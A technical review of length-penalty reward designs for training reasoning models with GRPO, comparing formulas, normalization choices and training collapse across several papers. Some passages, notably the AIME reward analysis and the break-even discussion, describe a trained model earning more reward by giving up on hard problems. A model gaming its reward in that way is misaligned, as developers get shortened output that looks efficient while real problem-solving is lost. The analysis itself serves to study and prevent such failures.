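Arora and Zanette left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it can cancel the length penalty's coefficient, α, a problem that applies to most length terms. Suppose every answer to a question is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The standard deviation is then α/√12. The shortest answer's reward is α/2 above the mean, so its advantage is √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. A mild penalty therefore affects training as strongly as a severe one. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

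Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, compared each rollout with the original model's answers to the same question:

reward = L̄_ref / L − 1 + λ(A − Ā_ref)

L̄_ref and Ā_ref are the original model's average length and accuracy on that question. In this formula, λ is the weight on accuracy, so raising it reduces the relative pressure on length. A right answer receives a higher reward on a question the original model usually gets wrong.

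The length term rewards both correct and wrong answers based on the ratio of the reference length to the answer's length. Cutting an answer from the reference length to half of it adds 1 to the reward, and halving it again adds another 2. Removing one token from a 500-token answer raises the reward about 64 times as much as removing one from a 4,000-token answer.

Luo and colleagues based the method on a test in which they sampled 512 solutions to each of 64 problems and sorted them by length into four intervals. For Marco-o1, an open reasoning model, accuracy fell steadily from 81.1% in the shortest interval to 75.3% in the longest. They concluded that shorter answers are generally more accurate, but QwQ's accuracy was lowest in the shortest interval, at 44.9%, and highest in the next one, at 49.9%.

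Training nevertheless improved both models. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, Marco-o1-7B's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8% while its answers shortened from 932 tokens to 554. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.3% while its answers shortened from 1,717 tokens to 1,121. The reward for short wrong answers may have done little harm because each model trained only on answers its original version had written, and clipping limited how far it could move from that version.

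### Averaging the penalty to zero

Arora and Zanette's term narrows the gap between right and wrong answers, since a right answer of average length earns 1 − α/2 instead of 1. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, designed a penalty that keeps the gap intact. They adapted the Kimi formula, applied it only to right answers and centred it on their mean length μ:

length term = −λ(L − μ) / (L_max − L_min)

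The shortest and longest lengths also come from the right answers alone. The length terms for those answers sum to zero, so the average reward is still 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar term but divides by the standard deviation. Ning and colleagues argue that centring prevents the model from becoming less accurate in order to give shorter answers, because a group's total reward can rise only if more of its answers are right.

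They are correct about the total, but GRPO updates the model by comparing individual rollouts. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a question, one long and one short, and uses them equally often. Suppose also that the group is large and λ is 0.2.

| | Long way | Short way |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Length term when right | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| Average reward | 0.82 | 0.88 |

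The average reward over both ways is 0.85, the same as the model's accuracy. The short rollouts score above that average and the long ones below it, so training makes the short way more common. This holds for any mix of the two. A model that at first tried the short way only occasionally would fall from 90% accuracy to 80%, and its average reward would fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

The break-even accuracy ratio for a single rollout is between 0.80 and 0.83, depending on the mix, so a short approach that is right more than 75% of the time would always be favoured. Centring makes the ratio 1 for the group as a whole, but not for the comparisons between rollouts that determine the update. Other penalties that measure length relative to the rest of the group can have the same effect, because each rollout gains by being shorter than the others even if the group as a whole gains nothing.

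Ning and colleagues report that the centred penalty alone could still reduce accuracy as it shortened reasoning. In their final runs, they applied the penalty only to questions that every rollout answered correctly. On the rest, they reversed its sign to reward longer reasoning. But when every answer is right, centring the penalty has no effect, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. The final runs therefore don't test whether a centred penalty protects accuracy.

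The penalty coefficient in those runs was only 0.0001, but the penalty was not necessarily mild. When every answer in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient, apart from the effect of any small constant the software adds to the divisor.

The results were mixed. The experiments used an enlarged GSM8K dataset and Llama 3.2 1B, adapted to reason by feeding its internal states back into itself instead of writing words. One version went from an average of 8 reasoning tokens to 3.8, with little change in accuracy (49.7% to 50.1%). Another went from 10.3 tokens to 3.9, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%.

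DRPO, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compared, gives correct answers different weights depending on their length. It keeps the learning signal positive for all of them, so a long correct answer is never penalized as if it were wrong.

### Hard limits and soft zones

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary reward for correctness but cuts off every rollout at a fixed number of tokens. A rollout earns 1 if it gives the right answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. The prompt includes the limit.

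Tokens within the limit are not penalized, so the incentive to write less comes only from rollouts that may exceed it. If the limit cuts off some correct answers, the model can finish more of them by writing shorter answers on average. Once nearly all of them fit, this incentive disappears and responses can keep growing, as they did in the *Ring-Zero* runs.

The developer must choose the limit. If it is far below the model's current length, few correct answers fit within it for the model to learn from. Hou and colleagues therefore also tried lowering the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They started each new round from the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on older AIME problems. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

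| Model | Before training | Limit of 2,000 at once | Limit tightened in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Only the DeepSeek model kept its accuracy. It was also the only one that had not already gone through reinforcement learning, so ordinary training gains may have offset a loss caused by the limit. Tightening the limit in rounds helped the two small models but not QwQ.

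In tests that allowed up to 32,768 tokens, the models often exceeded the training limit. After training with a 2,000-token limit, the DeepSeek model still averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it can still reason deeply about hard problems. Another possible explanation is that training taught the model little about such problems, because it learns nothing from a group of rollouts if none reaches a right answer within the limit.

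Training can also combine a limit with a penalty. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training with a 4,096-token limit shortened answers on MATH500, and adding a length penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy.

A hard limit gives a sound line of reasoning no credit if it runs out of room. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, softens the limit with a penalty that rises gradually:

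- up to 16,384 tokens, the length term is 0;
- from there to 20,480 tokens, it falls in a straight line from 0 to −1;
- beyond 20,480 tokens, where generation stops, it is −1.

Inside the soft zone, each additional thousand tokens lowers the reward by 0.24. DAPO scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so a right answer at the end of the zone gets 0 and still beats a short wrong answer. If right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, the two would tie. A developer who borrows the soft zone should therefore check the size of the penalty against the scale of the quality reward, as well as choosing where the zone starts and how wide it is.

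The DAPO team wanted stable training more than short answers. Excluding cut-off rollouts from the update raised a Qwen2.5-32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Changing the clipping rule then raised it to 38%, and adding the soft zone raised it to 41%. Because the team added these changes one after another, the soft zone's three-point gain may depend on the earlier changes.

### A target length in the prompt

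With the formulas above, the developer fixes the trade-off during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set it for each question. They added an instruction to every training prompt to think for N tokens, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = A − α|N − L|

with α = 0.0003. In this version, L1-Exact, each token below the target costs as much as each token above it, at a rate of 0.30 per thousand. A model that finds the answer early is therefore paid to keep writing. Missing the target by 3,333 tokens cancels the whole reward for a right answer. If the target is 4,000, a right answer of 500 tokens scores −0.05, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens.

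After 700 training steps, they trained the model for another 120 with a reward that treats N as a maximum:

reward = A × clip(α(N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Under this reward, called L1-Max, a right answer that uses exactly the budget scores 0.5. Shorter right answers score higher, up to the maximum of 1 at 1,667 tokens under budget. A right answer more than 1,667 tokens over budget scores 0, the same as a wrong one. The 0.5 ensures that a right answer slightly over budget still scores higher than a wrong one.

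Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. On four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max averaged 46.2% with 720 tokens per answer, and L1-Exact averaged 41.2% with 758. A Qwen model of similar size that was not trained for long reasoning scored about the same as L1-Exact, averaging 41.0% with 752 tokens. L1-Max may do better because it can use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones, while L1-Exact targets the same length for every problem.

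L1's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but 20–40% off on other subjects. Because these figures use averages, answers that are too long and too short can cancel out. However, individual mathematics answers also usually stayed close to the requested length.

The method did not transfer easily to a larger model. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B with the exact formula and the same α, drawing targets from five fixed values between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens to make the task easier. The model improved at mathematics and programming, but its length errors shrank much more slowly than in their trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it did not learn to keep strictly to a budget. Jaghouar and colleagues thought the runs were too short and wondered whether a stronger penalty would have helped. However, the penalty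 was already strong for large misses, since at this α a right answer 3,334 tokens off target scores below zero.

NAVER used both L1 rewards for its own reasoning model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the prompt gave a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. NAVER trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact reward, to teach it to follow a budget, then about 100 steps with the maximum reward, to shorten its reasoning where possible. All the main benchmark tests capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens, so they don't show how well the model follows different budgets.

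A small set of fixed budgets resembles the effort settings, such as low, medium and high, that many products offer. A developer can train these settings the same way, by naming the setting in the prompt and giving each one its own target length or penalty coefficient.

### Scoring the same four rollouts

The next table applies these formulas to the four rollouts from the background section, using example settings suited to traces of a few thousand tokens. The O1-Pruner calculation uses the group's average length (2,125 tokens) and accuracy (50%) in place of the original model's.

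| Reward | Right, 1,000 tokens | Right, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens | Wrong, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat charge, 0.05 per thousand | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.025 | −0.20 |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 1.36 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| O1-Pruner, λ = 2 | 2.13 | 0.71 | **2.25** | −1.47 |
| Centred penalty, λ = 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
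| ThinkPrune, limit 2,000 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO, soft zone from 2,000 to 4,000 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | −2 |
| L1-Exact, target 3,000 | 0.40 | **1** | −0.75 | **−0.30** |
| L1-Max, budget 3,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the formulas reward the short right answer most, then the long right answer, then the two wrong answers. Bold marks the exceptions. The flat penalty, Kimi k1.5 and DAPO also give the two wrong answers different rewards, so the length of a wrong answer affects what the model learns.

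L1-Exact reverses the order within each pair, ranking the longer answer higher because it is closer to the target of 3,000 tokens. ThinkPrune gives the long right answer the same score as the wrong ones. That answer's GRPO advantage falls from +1 under a correctness-only reward to −0.58, so training makes its correct reasoning less likely. With a limit of 3,500 tokens, both right answers would score 1 and ThinkPrune's formula would have no effect on this group.

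O1-Pruner gives the 500-token wrong answer the highest reward of the four. Luo and colleagues use the reward directly as the advantage, so training would reinforce this answer most strongly. The short right answer gets the highest reward only if λ is above 2.13, and both right answers score higher than the short wrong one only if λ is above 3.54.

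## Why training collapses into short answers, and which answers to penalise

Some training runs shorten a model's reasoning for several hundred steps with little harm, then collapse, meaning that length and accuracy both fall suddenly and don't recover. Lee and colleagues trained one model with a range of rewards to find out why this happens. They attribute it to penalising the length of wrong answers, and recommend a correct-only length term, which gives every wrong answer the same reward whatever its length. The study's own results fit this explanation poorly, so most of the good reasons to follow its advice come from other work.

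### One model under different rewards

Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. The runs differed only in their reward, and each had 16 rollouts per question, a cap of 8,192 reasoning tokens and 1,200 training steps. They tested each model on MATH-500 every 200 steps, and counted a run as collapsed if its reasoning averaged under 500 tokens and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

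The central experiment kept a brevity bonus for right answers fixed and varied a length term for wrong ones. Apart from a separate reward for correct formatting, the paper gives the formula as

right answer: 1 + 0.3(1 − L/8,192)

wrong answer: −β(1 − L/8,192)

Before training, the model scored 88.8% and used 5,553 tokens per response. The table shows accuracy and token counts during training. The token counts include the final answer, but the 500-token threshold applies only to the reasoning.

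| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
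| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs that applied a length term to wrong answers collapsed, even the one whose coefficient for wrong answers (β) was 0.01, a thirtieth of the coefficient for right answers. With β = 0, so that the length term applied only to right answers, one run did not collapse, but another with a different random seed did. Lee and colleagues conclude that limiting the length term to right answers is necessary for stable training but not sufficient.

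Even the surviving run had deteriorated more than its MATH-500 score suggests. By step 1,200, its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 harder problems, had fallen from 55.3% to 33.2%. On AIME 2025, it solved three of 30 problems, down from nine before training. Its MATH-500 accuracy had also started to fall, so the run may have been collapsing too, but more slowly and starting with the hardest problems.

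### How a tiny penalty gets full weight

Lee and colleagues trace collapse to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two wrong answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 510, a reward that subtracts 0.3 × L/8,192 gives −0.0183 and −0.0187. Each reward is 0.00018 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.00018, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A coefficient of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the coefficient. Arora and Zanette left out the division because of this cancellation.

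A right answer paired with a wrong one would also get +1 and −1. Training therefore favours a wrong answer over another that is ten tokens longer as strongly as it favours a right answer over a wrong one. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for any group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

The advantage stays bounded as the two lengths converge, although Lee and colleagues say it diverges to infinity. Their formula gives exactly 1 for any difference in length between two rollouts, because the gap between the rewards shrinks in proportion to their standard deviation. In a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for a group of 16, and the squares of the advantages always add up to G. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives slightly lower limits, 0.71 for two rollouts and 3.75 for 16.) A group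 whose answers are all wrong therefore produces an update of ordinary size, in a direction unrelated to correctness.

Each token affects the advantage more as lengths converge. In a group where every answer is wrong, an answer gains 1 in advantage by being 1,000 tokens shorter if the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, but by being only 100 tokens shorter if the standard deviation is 100.

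In practice, a small constant in the divisor limits this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.0001 when training models to recommend films, books and music. With that constant, the answers of 500 and 510 tokens get advantages of about ±0.65 at a coefficient of 0.3 and ±0.06 at 0.01. Wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens still get ±0.92 at 0.01. A tiny coefficient therefore has nearly its full effect unless the lengths are almost equal.

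A similar problem arose in training the recommendation models. In one version, the reward for a title depended on how many people had suggested it, and the division could give a title suggested by one person the same advantage as a title suggested by everyone. A run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally. Li and colleagues describe the amplification as a worst case.

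The length penalty has much less effect in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards. With a coefficient of 0.01, a gap of 2,000 tokens between two wrong answers separates their advantages by about 0.005 in an evenly split group, but by nearly 2 in an all-wrong pair. Lee and colleagues argue that the slight pressure in mixed groups accumulates over thousands of steps, but at this coefficient it is hundreds of times weaker than the pressure in all-wrong groups. If penalising the length of wrong answers causes collapse at 0.01, most of the effect must come from all-wrong groups.

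The share of all-wrong groups depends on the questions and the length limit. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all 16 rollouts wrong in 2.8% of groups. In *TRiMS* (2026), more than half of the groups were all wrong early in training, which is one reason to delay a penalty that applies to wrong answers.

### A sign that contradicts the explanation

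The published formula gives longer wrong answers higher rewards. With β = 0.10, a wrong answer scores −0.094 at 500 tokens and −0.051 at 4,000. In their analysis, however, Lee and colleagues assume that a wrong answer's reward falls as it gets longer. The exact formulas for all three runs, given in the paper's appendix, have the same sign as the published formula.

If the runs used that formula, groups with only wrong answers pushed the model towards longer answers, and it still collapsed. The marked onset of collapse came at step 600 with β = 0.01, step 800 with 0.05 and step 1,000 with 0.10. This fits the formula as printed, since the extra reward for long wrong answers may have delayed collapse. If the sign is a misprint, stronger penalties delayed collapse, which the explanation doesn't predict. Lee and colleagues attribute the timing to early fluctuations. They may be right, because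 there was only one run for each of these coefficients, and the two runs with β = 0 differed more from each other than the run with 0.01 did from the run with 0.10.

The study also tested a flat penalty, versions of the published methods GRPO-LEAD and ReCUT, and Lee and colleagues' own reward, ACOER. The next table lists what each formula favours as published.

| Reward | Among right answers | Among wrong answers | Outcome |
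|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No preference | No preference | Stable |
| β = 0 | Shorter | No preference | One run stable, one collapsed |
| β of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 | Shorter | Longer | All three collapsed |
| GRPO-LEAD | Shorter | No preference | Collapsed |
| ReCUT | Shorter | Longer | Collapsed |
| Flat charge | Shorter | Shorter | Collapsed |
| ACOER | Shorter | No preference | Stable |

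Only the flat length penalty applies to long wrong answers. Lee and colleagues report that training collapsed with all eight methods that apply a continuous length term to wrong answers, and with one of the six other methods. However, the eight include GRPO-LEAD, whose formula gives every wrong answer −1, and the two groups add up to 14, not the study's 11 configurations.

The collapsed runs all favour shorter right answers. Lee and colleagues treat this preference as a secondary cause that acts by chance, but it may well be the main one. The coefficient cancels both in groups where every answer is right and in groups where every answer is wrong, and a model that starts at 88.8% on MATH-500 probably produces many more all-right groups than all-wrong ones.

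Groups with only one wrong answer have nearly the same problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 answers are right, the longer right ones can get negative advantages. Under a correctness-only reward, each right answer has an advantage of +0.26. If the length term lowers one right answer's reward by about 0.06 more than it lowers the group's average reward, that answer's advantage turns negative, and training makes its correct reasoning less likely. In an evenly split group, the length term would have to lower the answer's reward by about 0.5 more than the average to have the same effect.

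### Telling collapse from a price that is too high

Accuracy falls both when training collapses and when the penalty is too high, and the two can look the same on a graph of accuracy and length. The average reward can be used to distinguish them because it rises when the penalty is too high, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-1B.

With the flat length penalty, the average reward is accuracy minus 0.3 × tokens/8,192. On MATH-500, the model went from 88.8% accuracy with 5,553 tokens to 86.8% with 3,279 tokens at step 400, then to 68.0% with 561 tokens at step 1,200. The table applies the formula to all four benchmarks. The results are approximate because the token counts include the final answer and the tests allowed longer responses than training did.

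| Average reward | Before training | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MATH-Hard | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

On MATH-500 the final policy received a lower reward than the policy from step 400, 800 steps earlier. At 561 tokens per response, it would have needed 77% accuracy to match the earlier reward. The fall from 0.75 is too large to be noise in a test of 500 questions, although the gap between 0.68 and 0.66 could be noise. The drop on MATH-Hard is even larger. A penalty that was merely too high would not explain these losses, because the step-400 policy scored higher even with the penalty included.

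On AIME 2025, which has the hardest problems, the reward instead kept rising while accuracy fell from 30% to zero, so with this length penalty, giving up earned the model more reward than trying to solve the problems. One run can therefore have both failures, and lowering the coefficient would address only the one caused by the size of the penalty.

Training can lower the average reward because GRPO compares answers within a group after dividing their rewards by the group's standard deviation. In a group where every answer is right and the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, an extra 1,000 tokens lowers an answer's advantage by 1. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, the gap in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is 2. The update therefore gives 1,000 tokens half the weight of a right answer, although the reward formula subtracts only 0.037 for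 them. The pressure for brevity increases as the model's answers become more alike in length. If the standard deviation falls to 100 tokens, each extra token carries ten times as much weight.

*Step-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar fall in accuracy in another setting, from about 82% to 74%, as a fixed token penalty shortened the answers. Either failure could cause such a fall. Length can also collapse without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO because the model learned to answer questions about audio without writing out its reasoning.

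Lee and colleagues found that the share of groups whose rewards are all equal may give early warning of collapse. It stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in runs that collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. A developer who logs this share and the average reward can stop the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### What ACOER changes

ACOER stands for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. Wrong answers get no length term, and a right answer earns

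1 + α · ln(1 + 5(1 − L/B)) / ln 6

The bonus is zero when the length L equals the budget B and approaches α as the length approaches zero. Both B and α change during training:

- B is 85% of a running average of the lengths of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens.
- α starts at 0.02. After the first 200 steps it rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over 100 steps. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

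The logarithm is undefined for correct answers longer than 1.2B, which is only 2% above the running average, so the training code presumably sets a lower limit on the bonus.

After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, compared with 88.8% and 5,553 tokens before training. Length fell by 62%, and accuracy barely changed overall but dropped on the hardest problems. On OlympiadBench, accuracy stayed at 55.3% while length fell by 46%. Some of the reduction came from reinforcement learning itself, since training on correctness alone for 1,000 steps cut the length on MATH-500 to 4,091 tokens and kept accuracy at 88.8%. ACOER's responses were 48% shorter than that.

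It isn't clear that the adaptive parts prevented collapse. By Wei and colleagues' algebra, α cancels in groups where every answer is right, so lowering it reduces the pressure to shorten answers only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. The moving budget keeps the bonus for an average answer from growing as answers get shorter, but it also makes each saved token count for more. The adaptive result comes from one run, and the fixed correct-only term also avoided collapse in one of its two runs. Each run took about 48 GPU-hours, which limited the number of repeats.

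Stopping early would have achieved much of the same token saving on MATH-500. At step 400, a third of the way through training, the ReCUT run scored 87.6% with 2,487 tokens, and the run with β = 0, which later collapsed, scored 87.8% with 2,778. Neither had lost much accuracy yet. ACOER did better on MATH-Hard, scoring 78.1% with 3,509 tokens, compared with 73.6% and 4,191 tokens for the ReCUT checkpoint.

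### DLER's rival diagnosis

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA attribute the loss of accuracy to poor optimization rather than crude penalties. They used one of the simplest length penalties, the hard limit also used in ThinkPrune, and changed the training method. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per question and a limit of 4,000 tokens.

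They found that tighter limits made the advantages noisier, because training gave zero reward to many responses that would have been right under a looser limit. To address this, they subtracted the group's mean as usual but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily under GRPO. With the batch-wide division, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three percentage points higher at a similar response length. The paper's formal argument is weaker than this comparison, because they count any rescaling of the rewards as bias.

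The model's choice of words also became less varied, which limited the approaches it tried. The clipping rule blocked updates to about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of thought. Raising the upper clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 let more of these updates through and restored some variety.

Finally, many groups gave the model nothing to learn from because all 16 rollouts got the same score. At the start, all 16 scored 0 on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 scored 1 on about 40% of them. DLER discards both types of group and draws new questions until the batch is full. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

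Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute that shortfall to overfitting on easy questions. But under a hard limit, when all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the group can't directly push the model towards shorter answers. Discarding such groups more likely helps by making room for questions that provide a training signal.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average tokens over five benchmarks |
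|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before | 84.3% | 29.8% | 10,499 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, after DLER | 87.0% | 34.4% | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 93.6% | 55.4% | 7,747 |
| DeepSeek 7B, after DLER | 94.2% | 55.6% | 2,405 |
| Nemotron 8B, before | 95.4% | 66.4% | 5,996 |
| Nemotron 8B, after DLER | 95.0% | 63.5% | 2,735 |

Both DeepSeek models gained accuracy while their responses shrank by about 70% or more. But even with better optimization, Nemotron, a stronger model trained with a 6,000-token limit, lost almost three points on AIME. The team attributes the loss to public training data that was too easy for the model. They recovered it by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME and used an average of 3,237 tokens across the benchmarks.

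To test whether the choice of penalty mattered, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model using the same recipe with each of four length penalties, including L1-Max. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none was better than the others on both. On this evidence, the optimizer determines how good the trade-off can be, and the length penalty determines where on that trade-off the model ends up. The hard limit took the least compute to train with, because generation stops when a rollout reaches it.

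DLER and ACOER explain the collapse differently, but both apply length pressure only to correct answers. DLER's hard limit does this because wrong answers get zero whatever their length. The limit also gives every correct answer within it the same reward, so there is no pressure to shorten answers when a whole group is correct and within the limit. ACOER keeps that pressure.

Both teams also blame dividing by the group's standard deviation, but for opposite reasons. Lee and colleagues worry about groups whose rewards barely differ, while the NVIDIA team worries about rewards that vary too much. Neither team trained with a per-token penalty on wrong answers under both GRPO and the DLER recipe, which would best distinguish their explanations.

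### Alternatives to dividing by the group's spread

The next table compares the main alternatives on two pairs of rollouts, with a length penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens. The first pair is two correct answers, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 3,000. The second is a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length.

| Method | Two right answers | Right and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |
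| Don't divide | ±0.05 | ±0.5 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation, here 0.4 | ±0.125 | ±1.25 |
| Normalize correctness and length separately, with a weight of 0.1 on length | ±0.1 | ±1 |
| Discard groups that are all right or all wrong, then divide as in GRPO | 0 | ±1 |

Only standard GRPO gives the difference in length as much weight as the difference in correctness. Leaving out the division, or dividing by the batch's standard deviation, preserves the tenfold gap that the designer intended. The *TRL documentation*, which covers the Hugging Face training library that Lee and colleagues used, describes settings for both alternatives and warns that without any division, the size of each update depends directly on the scale of the rewards.

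Leaving out the division worked well for Arora and Zanette, but it can fail with other combinations of rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. In five runs without the division, the model never learned the format, whereas with standard GRPO it followed the format 76% of the time on average.

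The same NVIDIA team proposed GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, then rescales the sum across the batch. The designer's weights apply after the first normalization, so they no longer cancel. Wei and colleagues use the same approach. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's accuracy stayed between 46% and 48%, below the original 51.9%, as the ratio of correctness weight to length weight moved from 4:1 to 1:2. With separate normalization, the same ratios gave between 51% and 53%, although the two sets of runs also differed in optimizer settings.

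Changing a coefficient can have little effect even without cancellation. In the GDPO experiments, halving the length weight barely changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, even with separate normalization. The team attributes this to the difference in difficulty: meeting a length target is much easier than solving a hard mathematics problem, so the model learns to meet the target at almost any weight.

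When the length penalty is continuous, a filter that discards uniform groups has to check correctness instead of the total reward. Bay and Yearick describe DAPO's filter as one that drops groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, those are the all-right and all-wrong groups. With a penalty on each token, the rewards in an all-right group are almost never identical, so the filter would rarely drop it.

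### Which answers the length term should cover

The GDPO paper tests the correct-only rule more directly. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a reward for correctness plus a length reward of 1 for any answer within 4,000 tokens. In a second version, only correct answers could receive the length reward.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
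| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for all answers | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for all answers | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Restricting the length reward to correct answers raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO. Answers also became longer, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than a better trade-off between accuracy and length. On MATH, where the model was already right more than 93% of the time, the restriction made little difference.

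None of these runs collapsed into short answers, even when short wrong answers earned the length reward. In the GRPO run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training accuracy started to decline after about 400 steps, but the longest responses grew. Rewarding wrong answers for brevity therefore lowers accuracy on hard problems, but it doesn't always cause collapse. A pass-or-fail length reward may be safer than a per-token penalty because it stops favouring shorter answers once every answer in a group is within the length limit.

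The break-even accuracy ratio also supports the correct-only rule, and this argument doesn't depend on GRPO. Under a flat length penalty, the ratio can drop to zero on questions the model seldom gets right, which encourages the model to give up on them. With a fixed bonus for short correct answers, the ratio is the same on every question, so giving up is never worthwhile on a question the model can sometimes solve.

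The argument for applying the length penalty to wrong answers is that they waste the most tokens. DLER reports that the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME responses averaged 736 reasoning steps when wrong and 245 when right. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, they also found that wrong answers tended to be longer.

Many of those long attempts were unlikely to succeed. *Re²* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued wrong responses that had been cut off at various points. The longer the wrong beginning, the less likely the model was to reach the right answer, and for most responses the first 20% was enough to lower its chances significantly. A length penalty applied only to correct answers provides no direct incentive to abandon such an attempt.

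Wrong answers may not need a length penalty. After DLER training, wrong answers on AIME averaged 131 steps and right ones 108, although the training gave wrong answers the same reward whatever their length. The brevity the model learned on questions it could solve seems to have carried over to the ones it couldn't.

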